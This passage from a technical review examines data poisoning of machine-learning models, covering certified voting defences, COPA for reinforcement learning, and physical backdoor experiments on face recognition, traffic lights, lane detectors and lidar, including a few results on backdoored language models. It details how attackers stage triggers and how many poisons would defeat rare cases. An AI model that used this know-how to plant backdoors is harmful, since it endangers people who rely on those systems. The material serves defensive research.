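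| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
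| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The radius can never exceed half the number of models, so a large guarantee needs many models. But adding models leaves less data for each, which lowers accuracy. With 100 models for traffic signs, each gets about nine images per class. With 1,000 models for CIFAR-10, fewer than half of the predictions are correct, so there is no median radius.

These guarantees cover far fewer poisons than known attacks use. The CIFAR-10 attacks that Qi and colleagues used to compare filters had 150 poisons, far more than nine. The vote of 50 models is also much less accurate, reaching 70% on CIFAR-10 compared with 92% for an ordinary network in the same experiments.

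However, the radius is a worst-case figure, calculated as if a single poison could control a model's vote. Real attacks are less efficient. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, attacked language models with practical backdoors and found that voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

### Later improvements

Part of the worst case is avoidable, because an attacker gains nothing by corrupting a model that already votes for the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) exploits this by giving each example to $d$ models instead of one. It divides the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models, each on $d$ of the parts, so each model still sees a $1/k$ share of the data.

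Suppose four models were trained on the same clip, and on some scene two vote "brake", one votes "continue" and one votes "slow down". An attacker who replaces that clip and turns all four votes into "continue" narrows the gap between "brake" and "continue" by five: two for each "brake" vote, one for the "slow down" vote, and none for the vote that was already "continue". If all four had voted "brake", the gap would have narrowed by eight. The developer knows how each group of models votes, so they can use five instead of eight in the calculation.

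The gains are modest. With $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, the share of CIFAR-10 test images guaranteed a correct answer despite ten insertions rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and the share for traffic signs rose from 74.2% to 76.3%. This required 1,600 models instead of 50.

A guarantee can also be larger if it rules out only one particular harmful answer, rather than any change in the answer. Ghitu and Wicker calculate how many changes an attacker would need to produce that answer. In the braking example, suppose the other 40 votes are 35 for "slow down" and 5 for "accelerate". An attacker needs about 45 clips to replace "brake" with "continue", but 73 to make "accelerate" win, when it would lead "brake" by 78 votes to 77. A developer who would tolerate an unnecessary change from "brake" to "slow down", but not to "accelerate", can use the larger figure. Ghitu and Wicker used such guarantees for language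 models that operate software tools, and could rule out specified harmful tool calls when an attacker modified up to 0.5% of the training data.

### Count scenes, not clips

An attacker who stages one corner supplies 100 clips if 100 cars film it. Assigning clips to models by a hash of their pixel values would spread those 100 clips across about 83 of the 250 models on average. That is more than the 45 in the example, so one staged scene could void the guarantee. About 50 passing cars would be enough.

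The developer can prevent this by grouping clips by place before hashing them, so that every clip from the same place goes to the same model. The staged corner can then corrupt only one model, however many cars film it. The radius of 45 then means 45 scenes, each of which the attacker has to stage.

This follows from the voting rule, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. The unit can be any object an attacker might corrupt, as long as no other corruptible object affects which part it goes to. If one object can reach several parts, the vote can tolerate correspondingly fewer corrupted objects. Suppose a developer divides the map into squares and hashes each clip by its square. A scene staged where four squares meet could reach four models, so a gap of 90 votes would protect against only 11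 such scenes.

The condition about other objects rules out some natural ways of grouping clips. If the developer used a clustering algorithm to group clips that look alike, a staged clip could change the clusters and move genuine clips to different models, and the proof would fail. Grouping clips by fixed map squares avoids this problem.

For videos filmed at home, the developer can group the data by contributor, and a radius of 45 would then protect against 45 dishonest accounts. A robot dataset from five contributors could supply data to at most five models, and the radius could be no more than two.

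### Most models never see a rare case

Suppose a fleet has recorded only 20 clips of a school bus with its stop arm extended. At most 20 of the 250 models can train on those clips, so at least 230 train without any example of an extended stop arm. If the developer groups the data by place and all 20 clips come from one place, only one model trains on them.

If the 230 models treat the bus like any other parked vehicle, they vote "continue". Even if the other 20 all vote "stop", "continue" wins by 210 votes, so the wrong answer has a certified radius of about 105. The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, whether or not it is correct.

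A certified radius of 45 means that deleting any 45 training examples would leave the answer unchanged, whether an attacker staged them or a car recorded them by chance. So if the fleet has 45 or fewer clips of some situation, those clips had no effect on any answer with that radius. This protects against a small number of poisons, but it is a drawback when the clips are genuine, because Feldman's work on long-tailed data shows that a model may need to learn from single examples.

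More clips help, but the number of models that have one grows slowly. With random assignment, it takes about 173 clips for half of the 250 models to have at least one. The 1,900 genuine lorry clips in the earlier example would give the models an average of about eight each.

The vote can still get some rare cases right, because learning common cases can help with some rare ones. The danger is greatest in cases like the stop arm, where common examples suggest the wrong answer.

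Gosch and colleagues measured how badly partitioning can fail when data are sparse, by classifying the nodes of a network called Cora-ML from a small number of labelled nodes. With 281 parts, each model had an average of four labelled nodes for seven classes. Accuracy had already fallen to close to 40% at 80 parts, compared with 79% for one model trained on all the data. They recovered much of the loss by having each model label more nodes and then train on those labels. But a driving model trained without any examples of stop arms can't label one.

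A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a case right, no defence with $N$ training examples can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisons, up to a constant factor. If this is true, partition aggregation is already close to the best possible defence, provided it uses the learner that needs the fewest examples.

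The conjecture also gives a rough idea of how fragile rare cases are. Suppose a model needs ten clips of a stop arm to learn the rule, and only 20 of the fleet's million clips show one. A random sample would have to contain about 500,000 clips to include ten, so $N/n$ is only two.

### COPA and whole trajectories

A robot or car acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it sees next. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapted partition aggregation to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from logs of earlier attempts. Each log, called a trajectory, lists the situation, action and reward at every step.

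COPA hashes whole trajectories, so a recording counts as one insertion even if an attacker corrupts every step of it, including the actions. This way of counting suits robot demonstrations, where the attacker may control both the scene and the movements.

Wu and colleagues propose three ways to combine the votes:

- *Per-state aggregation* counts the votes at the current step only.
- *Temporal aggregation* adds up the votes from a fixed number of recent steps.
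- *Dynamic temporal aggregation* chooses how many recent steps to include, up to a limit, by looking for the largest average gap between the top two actions.

Adding up the votes from several steps can protect a step where the models are almost evenly split. Suppose the gaps at the last four steps were 22, 20, 20 and 2 votes, with the same action leading each time. The latest step alone has a radius of one. Over all four steps, the total gap is 64 and one corrupted model can reduce it by at most eight, so the radius is at least eight.

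Temporal aggregation works only if the right action stays the same for several steps. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the earlier votes for "continue" still count and may delay braking. Wu and colleagues tested the rules on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and a simulated driving task called Highway, using 50 models in the main tests. Temporal aggregation gave larger guarantees in Freeway, where good actions tend to persist. In Breakout and Highway, counting only the current step's votes was often better.

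COPA guarantees that the action at a given step won't change and that the total reward for a whole run won't fall below a minimum. To find this minimum, a search algorithm works out which actions an attacker who poisons a given number of trajectories could cause at each step, follows every resulting run, and takes the lowest total. The search assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which isn't true on a real road.

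The number of possible runs also grows very quickly. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) reports that COPA's reward search covers only 400 of the usual 2,000 steps in Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout.

### Adding noise during training

Liu and colleagues train 50 agents with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the result reveals little about any one trajectory. The noise also limits how much any one trajectory, including a poisoned one, can affect an agent, so each agent can learn from data that the others also use.

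The "levels" in the title refer partly to the unit of data that an attacker corrupts. An attacker who interferes during data collection, for example by staging a scene, can corrupt whole trajectories, while one who edits the stored data can change single steps.

If ordinary training with this noise gives an expected total reward $J$, then after poisoning the expected reward is at least

$$e^{-\varepsilon}(J - b\delta)$$

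where $b$ is the highest possible reward. The numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describe how much the poisons could affect training, with $\delta$ usually tiny. More poisons mean a larger $\varepsilon$, and more noise means a smaller one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is negligible, the agent keeps at least 61% of its reward. A guarantee of 50% allows $\varepsilon$ to reach about 0.69. Liu and colleagues get their best results from a related formula that tracks the effect of the noise more precisely.

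The table compares their method with COPA's per-state rule. It shows results for DQN, a standard learning algorithm, at noise levels that gave scores similar to COPA's. The last column gives the average number of poisoned trajectories that couldn't change the agent's action at a step.

| Game | Method | Average score | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No protection | 20.1 | None guaranteed |
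| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noise in training | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | No protection | 385.4 | None guaranteed |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noise in training | 320.8 | 7.6 |

The advantage is large in Freeway and small in Breakout. Both methods lose about a sixth of the score. More noise gives a larger guarantee but a lower score. In Breakout, raising the number of tolerated trajectories to 16.9 reduced the score to 268.4.

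Liu and colleagues also report that in Freeway their method guarantees at least half of the reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. This comparison is hard to interpret because 0.008% of the 976 trajectories in their Freeway dataset is less than one trajectory, so COPA's figure probably refers to a larger dataset. The new method's guarantees also hold with a stated probability rather than with certainty.

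For a backdoor, the guarantee on total reward is less useful than the guarantee on single actions, because the total reward guarantee could hold even if the agent fails every time the trigger appears. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound on average loss has the same limitation.

### Steering angles and arm movements

Voting works when models choose from a short list of actions, such as "brake" or "continue", and COPA needs such a list. If 250 models output steering angles instead, they may give 250 slightly different answers, so that no answer has a majority.

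Liu and colleagues' reward guarantee also applies to continuous actions, but their guarantee for single actions requires a list of separate choices. They tested the reward guarantee on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous movements. Noise reduced the average reward from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on the amount.

The voting argument also applies to numeric outputs such as steering angles if the developer uses the median. If a developer sorts the steering angles from 251 models, the median is the 126th. An attacker who corrupts 45 of the models can only move the median to somewhere between the original 81st and 171st angles. If those are 2° and 4° to the left, the attacker can't make the car turn right. This range is narrower when the models agree more closely.

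Robot arms are harder because a movement involves several joints. The median for each joint might come from a different model, so the combined movement could be one that no model output. If half the models output a movement around the left of a cup and half around the right, the combined movement might knock it over.

### Guarantees that trust the images

The largest certified radii are for attacks that change only labels. In Levine and Feizi's version for this case, the models share features learned from all the images without using their labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89% accuracy with a median radius of 392 changed labels. The best median radius against inserted images was nine, at 70% accuracy.

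*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels must be changed to flip each model's vote, rather than assuming that one is enough. The calculation is exact for extremely wide networks, whose training follows simpler mathematics. On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation had a median certified radius 26.5% larger than 1,000 models without it.

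With only ten models, each would see far more of the rare cases. But the guarantee doesn't apply to staged scenes. Someone who stages a scene adds images without changing any labels, and the guarantee assumes that the attacker changes only labels and that every image is trustworthy.

Other recent certificates allow altered images but have different limits. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) trains models on random subsets of the data and adds noise to the images. When telling handwritten 1s from 7s, this method could guarantee over 45% of answers against a clean-label backdoor that altered 2% of the training images. An earlier method that added noise without taking subsets gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% of the images were altered.

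Their attacker can only alter existing images, while someone who stages a scene inserts new ones. The benefit of limiting how much each image changes also disappears quickly as the allowed change grows. On the full set of digits, most of the benefit was gone at a distance of 2, which is about the same as turning four black pixels white and far less than the change a staged tyre makes.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) can handle arbitrary replacements by writing the attack, the whole training process and the test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. But the paper reports tests only on single-layer models with 80 to 320 training examples. In one experiment with 100 examples, the solver could prove the exact worst case within an hour only when the attacker changed fewer than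 six labels.

### Sharing pretrained features

If each model has too little data to learn what a lorry looks like, the developer could give all of them the same pretrained network and use the divided data only for the final decision. In Levine and Feizi's label-only version, 50 traffic-sign models individually averaged 96% accuracy, compared with 74% when each model learned everything from its own part of the data.

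The guarantee then covers only the data that the developer divided. If the shared network were trained on the same fleet recordings, a staged scene could influence all 250 models, and its effect would no longer be limited to one vote. The shared network therefore has to be trained on data the attacker couldn't reach.

Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, show how much is possible if the developer can make that assumption. They adapt CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to a new task using a few examples per class. To classify a picture, they measure its distance from every example of a class, discard the largest and smallest distances, and average the rest. They combine this average with the picture's distance from the class's written name. A few poisoned examples can shift the average only within known limits.

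On a version of ImageNet, 92% of answers were correct and guaranteed to stay so even if an attacker replaced any three examples, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. The method might help with rare cases, because the model needs only a few clips of each. But discarding extreme distances could remove the only clip of a lorry on its side, and the guarantee holds only if CLIP is clean.

### The cost of many models

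Training many models takes less compute than their number suggests, because each one uses only a small part of the data. On one graphics processor, Levine and Feizi's 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total to train, and 250 models took about 145 minutes. Finite aggregation takes more compute because it uses each example $d$ times, and Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits.

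Running the models is the greater problem, because a car would have to run all 250 networks on every camera frame. If they shared a computer designed for one network, each could use only 1/250 of the computer's capacity, which would lower accuracy further. Ghitu and Wicker also found that the delay from running the models was the main obstacle. They reduced it by fine-tuning only part of each model and sharing the rest, but this weakened the guarantees.

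## Experiments with photographs of real objects

As a defence, a filter that worked on real objects would need less computation than running hundreds of networks in a car. But most of the filter tests described so far used marks or noise that researchers added to image files. Two research groups have photographed people wearing real objects and tested whether standard filters could stop the resulting attacks. One group gave its poisons wrong labels, while the other kept the labels correct but also altered the images in its successful attacks.

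### Ten volunteers and seven objects

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors with a phone. They took 535 ordinary portraits and 2,670 with the volunteer wearing one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a bandana, white tape, clip-on earrings or one of two temporary face tattoos.

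The researchers planted a backdoor in a face-recognition network using photographs they took of volunteers wearing one of seven objects, all labelled with the name of one target person. These poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training set. When any of six of the objects served as the trigger, one standard network named the target in at least 98% of test photographs that showed the object, and its accuracy on ordinary portraits stayed at 98% or higher.

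The earrings worked only 69% of the time, because the network relied mostly on the middle of the face. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack success rate rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, the rate fell from 99% to 81%. A staged object may have little effect if it lies in a part of the scene that a driving model makes little use of.

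Wenger and colleagues then used the six effective triggers to test spectral signatures and activation clustering, which both look for poisons in a network's internal activations. Spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisons, depending on the object. Activation clustering found 41% to 54% but wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs. Removing the photographs that spectral signatures flagged and retraining the network lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

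Two defences that don't filter training data also did badly. Neural Cleanse looks for a small image change that makes a trained network give the same answer for every input. It detected 60% of the backdoors that used dot stickers, but none of those that used a tattoo or the bandana. STRIP blends each new input with clean images and checks whether the network's answer stays the same, which would suggest a strong trigger. It caught only 11% to 41% of the photographs with a trigger, because real objects tend to fade in the blend.

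### Why the filters did so badly

Wenger and colleagues' explanation is that a real object activates features that clean photographs also activate. A network that recognises faces has probably learned to represent things like glasses and scarves, whereas a block of random pixels resembles nothing in its training data. As evidence, they compared the network's activations for clean photographs with those for photographs showing each object, and found correlations from 0.33 to 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match.

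These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because they all come from a network whose trigger was the sunglasses, so the figures for the other five objects don't show how a network responds to its own trigger. The sunglasses had the lowest correlations of the six objects, at 0.60 in one late layer and 0.33 in a later one. The network therefore responded differently to its trigger, but the filters found sunglasses no more reliably than the other objects.

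The number of poisons may explain more. If poisons are a share $r$ of the whole training set and all go into one of $k$ equally large classes, their share of that class is

$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k}$$

With $r = 0.25$ and ten classes, poisons make up about 77% of the photographs labelled with the target's name. Spectral signatures fail even when poisons are half of a class. At 77%, the class average is closer to the poisons than to the clean photographs, so if each group were tightly clustered, the clean photographs would score about 11 times as high as the poisons. Activation clustering would also fail if it treated the smaller cluster as suspicious, because that cluster would contain the clean photographs.

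The share of poisons left in the training set also explains why retraining made so little difference. The set had about 428 ordinary portraits and 143 poisons. Removing 44% of the poisons leaves about 80, which is still around 16% of the training set. Wenger and colleagues found that 15% to 25% was enough for a successful attack.

The experiment shows that the filters failed when most of a class was poisoned, but not how they would handle a few staged clips among thousands of genuine ones. In another test, the researchers made poisons a smaller share of the data by adding 65 public figures to the dataset and making one of them the target. The sunglasses still worked every time, the bandana 98% of the time and the white tape 68%. But they tested the defences only at the 25% rate.

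### Other objects can set off the backdoor

Objects similar to a physical trigger can set off the backdoor by accident, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 common accessories, including hats, masks and scarves. More than half of the accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. A developer might notice such mistakes during ordinary testing, even without knowing the trigger.

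The sunglasses backdoor was more specific. The 26 accessories set it off only 20% of the time on average, and of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one ever did. This was because three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary portraits, so the network learned that glasses alone don't identify the target. When the researchers retrained the network without those three people, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

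Genuine examples of similar objects can therefore limit a backdoor, even if nobody collected them for that purpose. A filter that deleted the photographs of the three people in glasses because they looked unusual would have made this backdoor easier to trigger. In a separate test, adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas also greatly reduced accidental activations of the bandana backdoor. Fewer accidental activations make a backdoor harder to notice, so an attacker might add such photographs too.

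### Triggers that are already in public datasets

An attacker may not need to photograph anything, because public datasets already contain many pictures of two objects together. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched for such pictures in ImageNet and in Open Images, a large collection whose labels list all the objects in each picture.

The researchers built a graph with one point for each kind of object and a line between any two kinds that appeared in the same picture, weighted by the number of such pictures. An object connected to many others was a candidate trigger. For each trigger, they chose classes that often appeared with it but seldom with one another, so that the network would be less likely to learn the wrong association.

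In ImageNet, jeans appeared with mopeds, Siberian huskies and photocopiers, and chain-link fences appeared with tigers, cougars and Arctic foxes. The original pictures contain no poisons, so the researchers created a backdoor by relabeling pictures that contained the trigger as a target class, as an attacker might label a table with a pencil on it as a "chair". With poisons making up 20% of the training set, the triggers from Open Images worked 68% of the time on average. Accuracy on clean images was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor.

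Activation clustering found 9.7% of the poisons. Spectral signatures found 65%, but removing the flagged images and retraining lowered the attack success rate by only 4% on average. These experiments mostly used ten classes, so if the classes were equally large, the poisons made up about 71% of the target class by the same formula. The results therefore have the same limitation as the earlier ones with worn objects.

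A developer could use the same kind of graph to look for suspicious combinations. If almost every recording of an orange barrel also showed an overturned lorry, a reviewer could check where those recordings came from. But the graph can include only labelled objects, and a driving dataset may not have a label for barrels.

### Correct labels and altered photographs

Dao and colleagues kept the labels correct but added faint computed noise to photographs of the target person. In their 2024 paper, activation clustering removed 62% of these poisons, and SPECTRE, which adjusts for ordinary variation in the clean data, removed 73%. But the attack success rate stayed at 99.7%. Spectral signatures removed 97% of the poisons and stopped the attack, but had a sacrifice rate of nearly 20%. In the earlier example of a million clips with 100 poisons, filtering at those rates would delete 97 poisons and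 about 200,000 clean clips.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026), a newer version of the study, tested 15 defences and similarly found that most failed. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE removed some poisons but often flagged many clean images too. A method that repairs the trained network instead of filtering its data also worked well.

These results are more informative about noise than about objects, because the poisoned photographs don't show anyone wearing the trigger. The most effective version of the attack uses noise designed to make training on the altered photographs change the network in nearly the same way as training on mislabelled photographs of the trigger would.

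The noise also has to suit the victim's network. In one test with animal pictures, poisons designed for one type of network worked 81.5% of the time on that type and less than 1% of the time on three others. Designing the noise for all four types at once largely solved this problem for the attacker.

### Unaltered photographs with correct labels

Dao and colleagues tested a baseline that used unaltered, correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the trigger. This is the closest match to a staged scene in either group's work. In the 2024 experiments, the baseline worked for only one of five pairs of people.

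The 2026 experiments used 100 people instead of a small group of volunteers, and tested a fake beard as well as sunglasses. Dao and colleagues picked one pair of people at random for each object. They also ran tests with animals, in which a tennis ball or a phone beside a cat was meant to make the network classify the image as a koala or a red panda. Each attack used 26 to 30 poisons, which was 10% of the target class but less than 0.3% of the training set. The table gives the attack success rates when the researchers retrained the whole network.

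| Poisons | Sunglasses | Fake beard | Tennis ball | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object with the target, correct label | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Real photographs of the object, wrong label | 99.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 56.4% |
| Object added digitally, wrong label | 17.3% | 59.5% | 26.6% | 1.2% |
| Computed noise, correct label | 99.1% | 100% | 75.3% | 61.5% |

In the first row, only the face photographs are unaltered. The researchers had no photographs of koalas with tennis balls or red pandas with phones, so they pasted in the objects digitally. Retraining only the network's last layer did not improve the results in this row.

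Across both versions of the study, unaltered photographs with correct labels worked for one of seven pairs of faces. The sample is small, and all seven tests used accessories worn on the face. But wrong-label photographs of the same objects worked almost every time in 2026, so the sunglasses and beard were effective triggers, and the attack failed because the labels were correct.

The second and third rows also show why tests with digital objects can mislead. Real sunglasses photographed on a face worked far better than digital sunglasses added to a picture, even though both sets of poisons had wrong labels. Wenger and colleagues had found that digital sunglasses and bandanas were a good substitute for real ones, but their poisons made up as much as 40% of the training set, and they retrained only the last layers of the network. When Dao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the success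 rate for digital sunglasses rose from 17.3% to 72.7%. How much of the network was retrained may therefore explain part of the disagreement, and the number of poisons may explain more of it.

### When staging alone could work

A simple model shows why a correct label makes the attack much harder. Suppose a network estimates the probability $p$ that a photograph shows person B, and one of its weights responds to sunglasses. With binary cross-entropy loss, the gradient for that weight is $p - 1$ when a photograph of someone in sunglasses has the label "B".

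If the photograph shows B and the network already recognises B's face, $p$ might be 0.99, which gives a gradient of −0.01. If it shows person A with the false label "B", $p$ might be 0.01, which gives a gradient of −0.99. At that point in training, the mislabelled photograph changes the sunglasses weight 99 times as much as the correctly labelled one, which has little effect because the network can already predict the label from B's face.

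The sunglasses also have to outweigh the evidence of A's own face. Suppose the network normally scores A 4 points higher than B, and training on the staged photographs adds 1 point to B's score when sunglasses are present. The network will still recognise A. But if A and B look so similar that A leads by only half a point, the added point is enough to make the network identify A as B.

The one successful pair fits this explanation, because the network confused those two people even without poisons. Raising the poisons from 5% to 10% of B's photographs more than doubled the attack success rate, to 81.5%. Many of A's photographs may already have been close to the boundary, so that a slightly stronger association changed the network's answer for most of them.

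Staging alone is therefore most likely to work when the model already tends to make the mistake the attacker wants. A developer can look for these weaknesses by checking which classes the model confuses and whether particular objects make the confusion worse, without knowing whether anyone has staged a scene. The orange barrel in the lorry example would be a poor trigger by this standard, because a barrel on an empty road doesn't look much like an overturned lorry.

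An attacker could also look for a trigger that the network already associates with the target class. Zeng and colleagues computed a pattern with strong features of that class instead of choosing an arbitrary mark. They altered 0.05% of the training images in the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, and the pattern then worked 86% of the time. Earlier clean-label attacks with the same number of poisons worked less than 2% of the time. They also made a version that works on physical objects. However, they planted the backdoor by editing image files, so their results don't show that someone could plant it just by placing the pattern in front of a camera.

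An attacker using an arbitrary trigger can instead try to supply most of the class's training images. Zeng and colleagues found that adding an arbitrary mark to correctly labelled, otherwise unaltered CIFAR-10 images didn't work well unless about 70% of the target class carried it. At that share, the mark predicts the label almost as reliably as the object does.

If the same share applied to driving data, an attacker would need about 4,400 staged clips to outweigh the 1,900 genuine clips of overturned lorries. The fleet had only 20 genuine clips of a school bus with its stop arm extended, so 47 staged ones would be enough. The threshold for physical objects could be quite different, because it would depend on how easily the model can recognise the scene without the trigger. Whatever the threshold is, an attacker needs far fewer staged clips to reach it when there are few genuine ones.

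## Experiments on driving data

In the face experiments, training on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs produced a working backdoor for only one in seven pairs of people. A comparable attack on a simulated driving system did much more damage. It is the only experiment in this section in which the attacker rearranged the scene without editing the recordings. The other attackers edited camera images, laser scans or recorded vehicle paths, which is much cheaper than staging and recording real scenes.

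### Billboards beside traffic lights

Patel and colleagues used CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars, to train a network to tell red, yellow and green lights apart in a town with 24 traffic lights. The network classified 99.6% of lights correctly in that town but only 65.5% in a second town with 37 lights, so it needed more training there.

During this extra training, electronic billboards near some of the lights showed a cat when the light was red, a fish when it was yellow and a dog when it was green. After training, the attacker rearranged the pictures so that each colour appeared with a picture previously paired with another colour. A network retrained without the attack still classified 98.3% of lights correctly with billboards in view. The table shows the results for the poisoned networks.

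| Lights with billboards during training | Share of the town's lights | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy across the town | Accuracy with billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 34% | – | 35% |

Billboards at three lights did more than half as much damage as billboards at 18. The network also applied the association to lights that had no billboard during training. Accuracy fell most sharply when every light had a billboard, probably because the network then saw no examples in the second town that required it to look at the light itself. Even then, it didn't rely completely on the billboards, or it would have scored 0%, because every picture in the test was misleading.

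Correct labels were probably enough here partly because the network hadn't yet learned the second town's lights. If it gives a red light a probability of only 40%, the gradient for a weight that responds to the cat is −0.6, compared with −0.01 in the earlier example of a face the network already recognised. A billboard is also probably easier to see than a traffic light 35 metres away, the greatest distance at which the simulated car saved images.

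The number of images also matters. If each light supplied an equal share of the 37,200 training images, three lights supplied about 3,000, whereas the face attacks used about 30. But the attacker had to stage only three places to get that many images, because the car recorded 60 images a second.

A real attacker would have to keep the billboards synchronized with the lights throughout data collection. The network also appears to have classified whole camera images. A system that first cropped the image to each light would usually exclude the billboard.

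Patel and colleagues tested no defence, but one of their experiments suggests a partial one. With 18 poisoned lights, accuracy at those lights was 62% after retraining the whole network and 74% after retraining only the last layers, which hold 21% of the parameters. Freezing most of the network may therefore limit the damage, though the network may also learn less about the new town.

Spectral signatures or activation clustering might detect the attack on three lights, because the network clearly relied on the billboards. However, images from one junction also share buildings and trees, so an ordinary junction could form its own cluster. With 18 lights, about half of each class shows a billboard, and spectral signatures stop working at that share. It might be simpler to cover everything except the light and check whether the network's output changes. This test deletes no data and doesn't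 require the developer to suspect billboards.

### Images that change when software shrinks them

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used real traffic cones as a trigger but planted the backdoor by editing images. In one version, they added cones digitally and changed the lane annotations. In the other, the annotations looked correct, but the image contained a second, hidden picture.

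The poisoned images that Han and colleagues call "clean-annotation" showed an ordinary road to a reviewer. Before training, software shrank each image to the size the network needed, and the shrunken version showed a different road, with cones beside a lane that curved the other way. The annotation still described the first road, so despite the name, the label was wrong for the image the network received.

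The experiments tested four lane detectors on a public set of 3,626 training images, less than 3% of which were poisoned. When cones were present, the poisoned detectors' predicted direction of travel was wrong by an average of 21° to 35°, compared with about 1° to 4° for clean detectors shown the same cones.

Han and colleagues tested two defences, fine-pruning and a median filter. Fine-pruning removes a network's least active neurons and then retrains it briefly. The backdoor survived when only a few neurons were removed, and ordinary lane detection worsened when more were. The median filter was meant to erase the hidden picture, but it left the cones visible. The researchers ruled out Neural Cleanse and STRIP because both need a list of classes, which a lane detector doesn't have. They didn't test any filter that deletes training examples.

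They also placed real cones in front of two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo test car and a small unmanned vehicle, in a car park and on a road. In one run, the small vehicle classified a right turn as a left turn and hit roadside trees. The evidence is mainly example images and videos, but it shows that real cones can trigger a backdoor planted with digital ones.

The later paper *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses an image generator to add more natural-looking triggers. Its method raised the average success rate on four lane detectors by about 11% over earlier attacks, but it still edits the images.

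*TransCAB* (2022) used the shrinking trick on object detectors, with everyday photographs instead of driving scenes. The hidden pictures showed someone in a particular blue T-shirt with no box around them, so the detector learned to treat the wearer as background. Only 20 of the 14,041 training images (0.14%) were poisoned. With carefully selected poisons, the detector missed the wearer an average of 90% to 94% of the time across 16 real videos.

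With 20 randomly selected poisons, the success rate could be as low as 59%, apparently because many of the pictures didn't show the front of the shirt and some settings were over-represented. Someone who stages a scene can't choose which recordings the developer keeps, so their success rate would probably vary too. A more basic problem for a staged version of this attack is that an honest annotator would draw a box around the person in the T-shirt.

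*TransCAB* tested existing methods for detecting hidden pictures on 34 poisoned and 34 clean images. One method found 56% of the poisons without flagging any clean images. Another found 71% but also flagged 56% of the clean images, and a third found none. Prevention was easier, because shrinking each image twice, first to a random intermediate size, destroyed the hidden picture. This is a simple precaution for a developer who buys images, but it doesn't work against a staged scene, which looks the same at any size.

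Distance and light can also weaken a trigger. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* that digital triggers of a fixed size often failed on real objects, mainly because an object's apparent size changes with distance. They fixed this by scaling the trigger to fit each object, but they also changed the labels. A car that drives towards a staged scene records the trigger at many sizes, so the attacker gets some of this variation in size without editing images.

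### Extra points in a laser scan

In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) attacked detectors that find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in lidar scans, which are clouds of points marking where laser light bounced back to the sensor. They first adjusted the points in a dense ball until a different detector reported a car wherever the ball appeared. They then used software to add the ball to a car in 16 of 3,260 training scans (0.5%) from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The cars kept their correct labels.

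After training, the researchers added the ball to 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. PointPillars, the main detector they attacked, reported a car instead of the person 73% of the time. In a control experiment, they trained and tested the detector with a ball of randomly placed points, and the rate was 42%.

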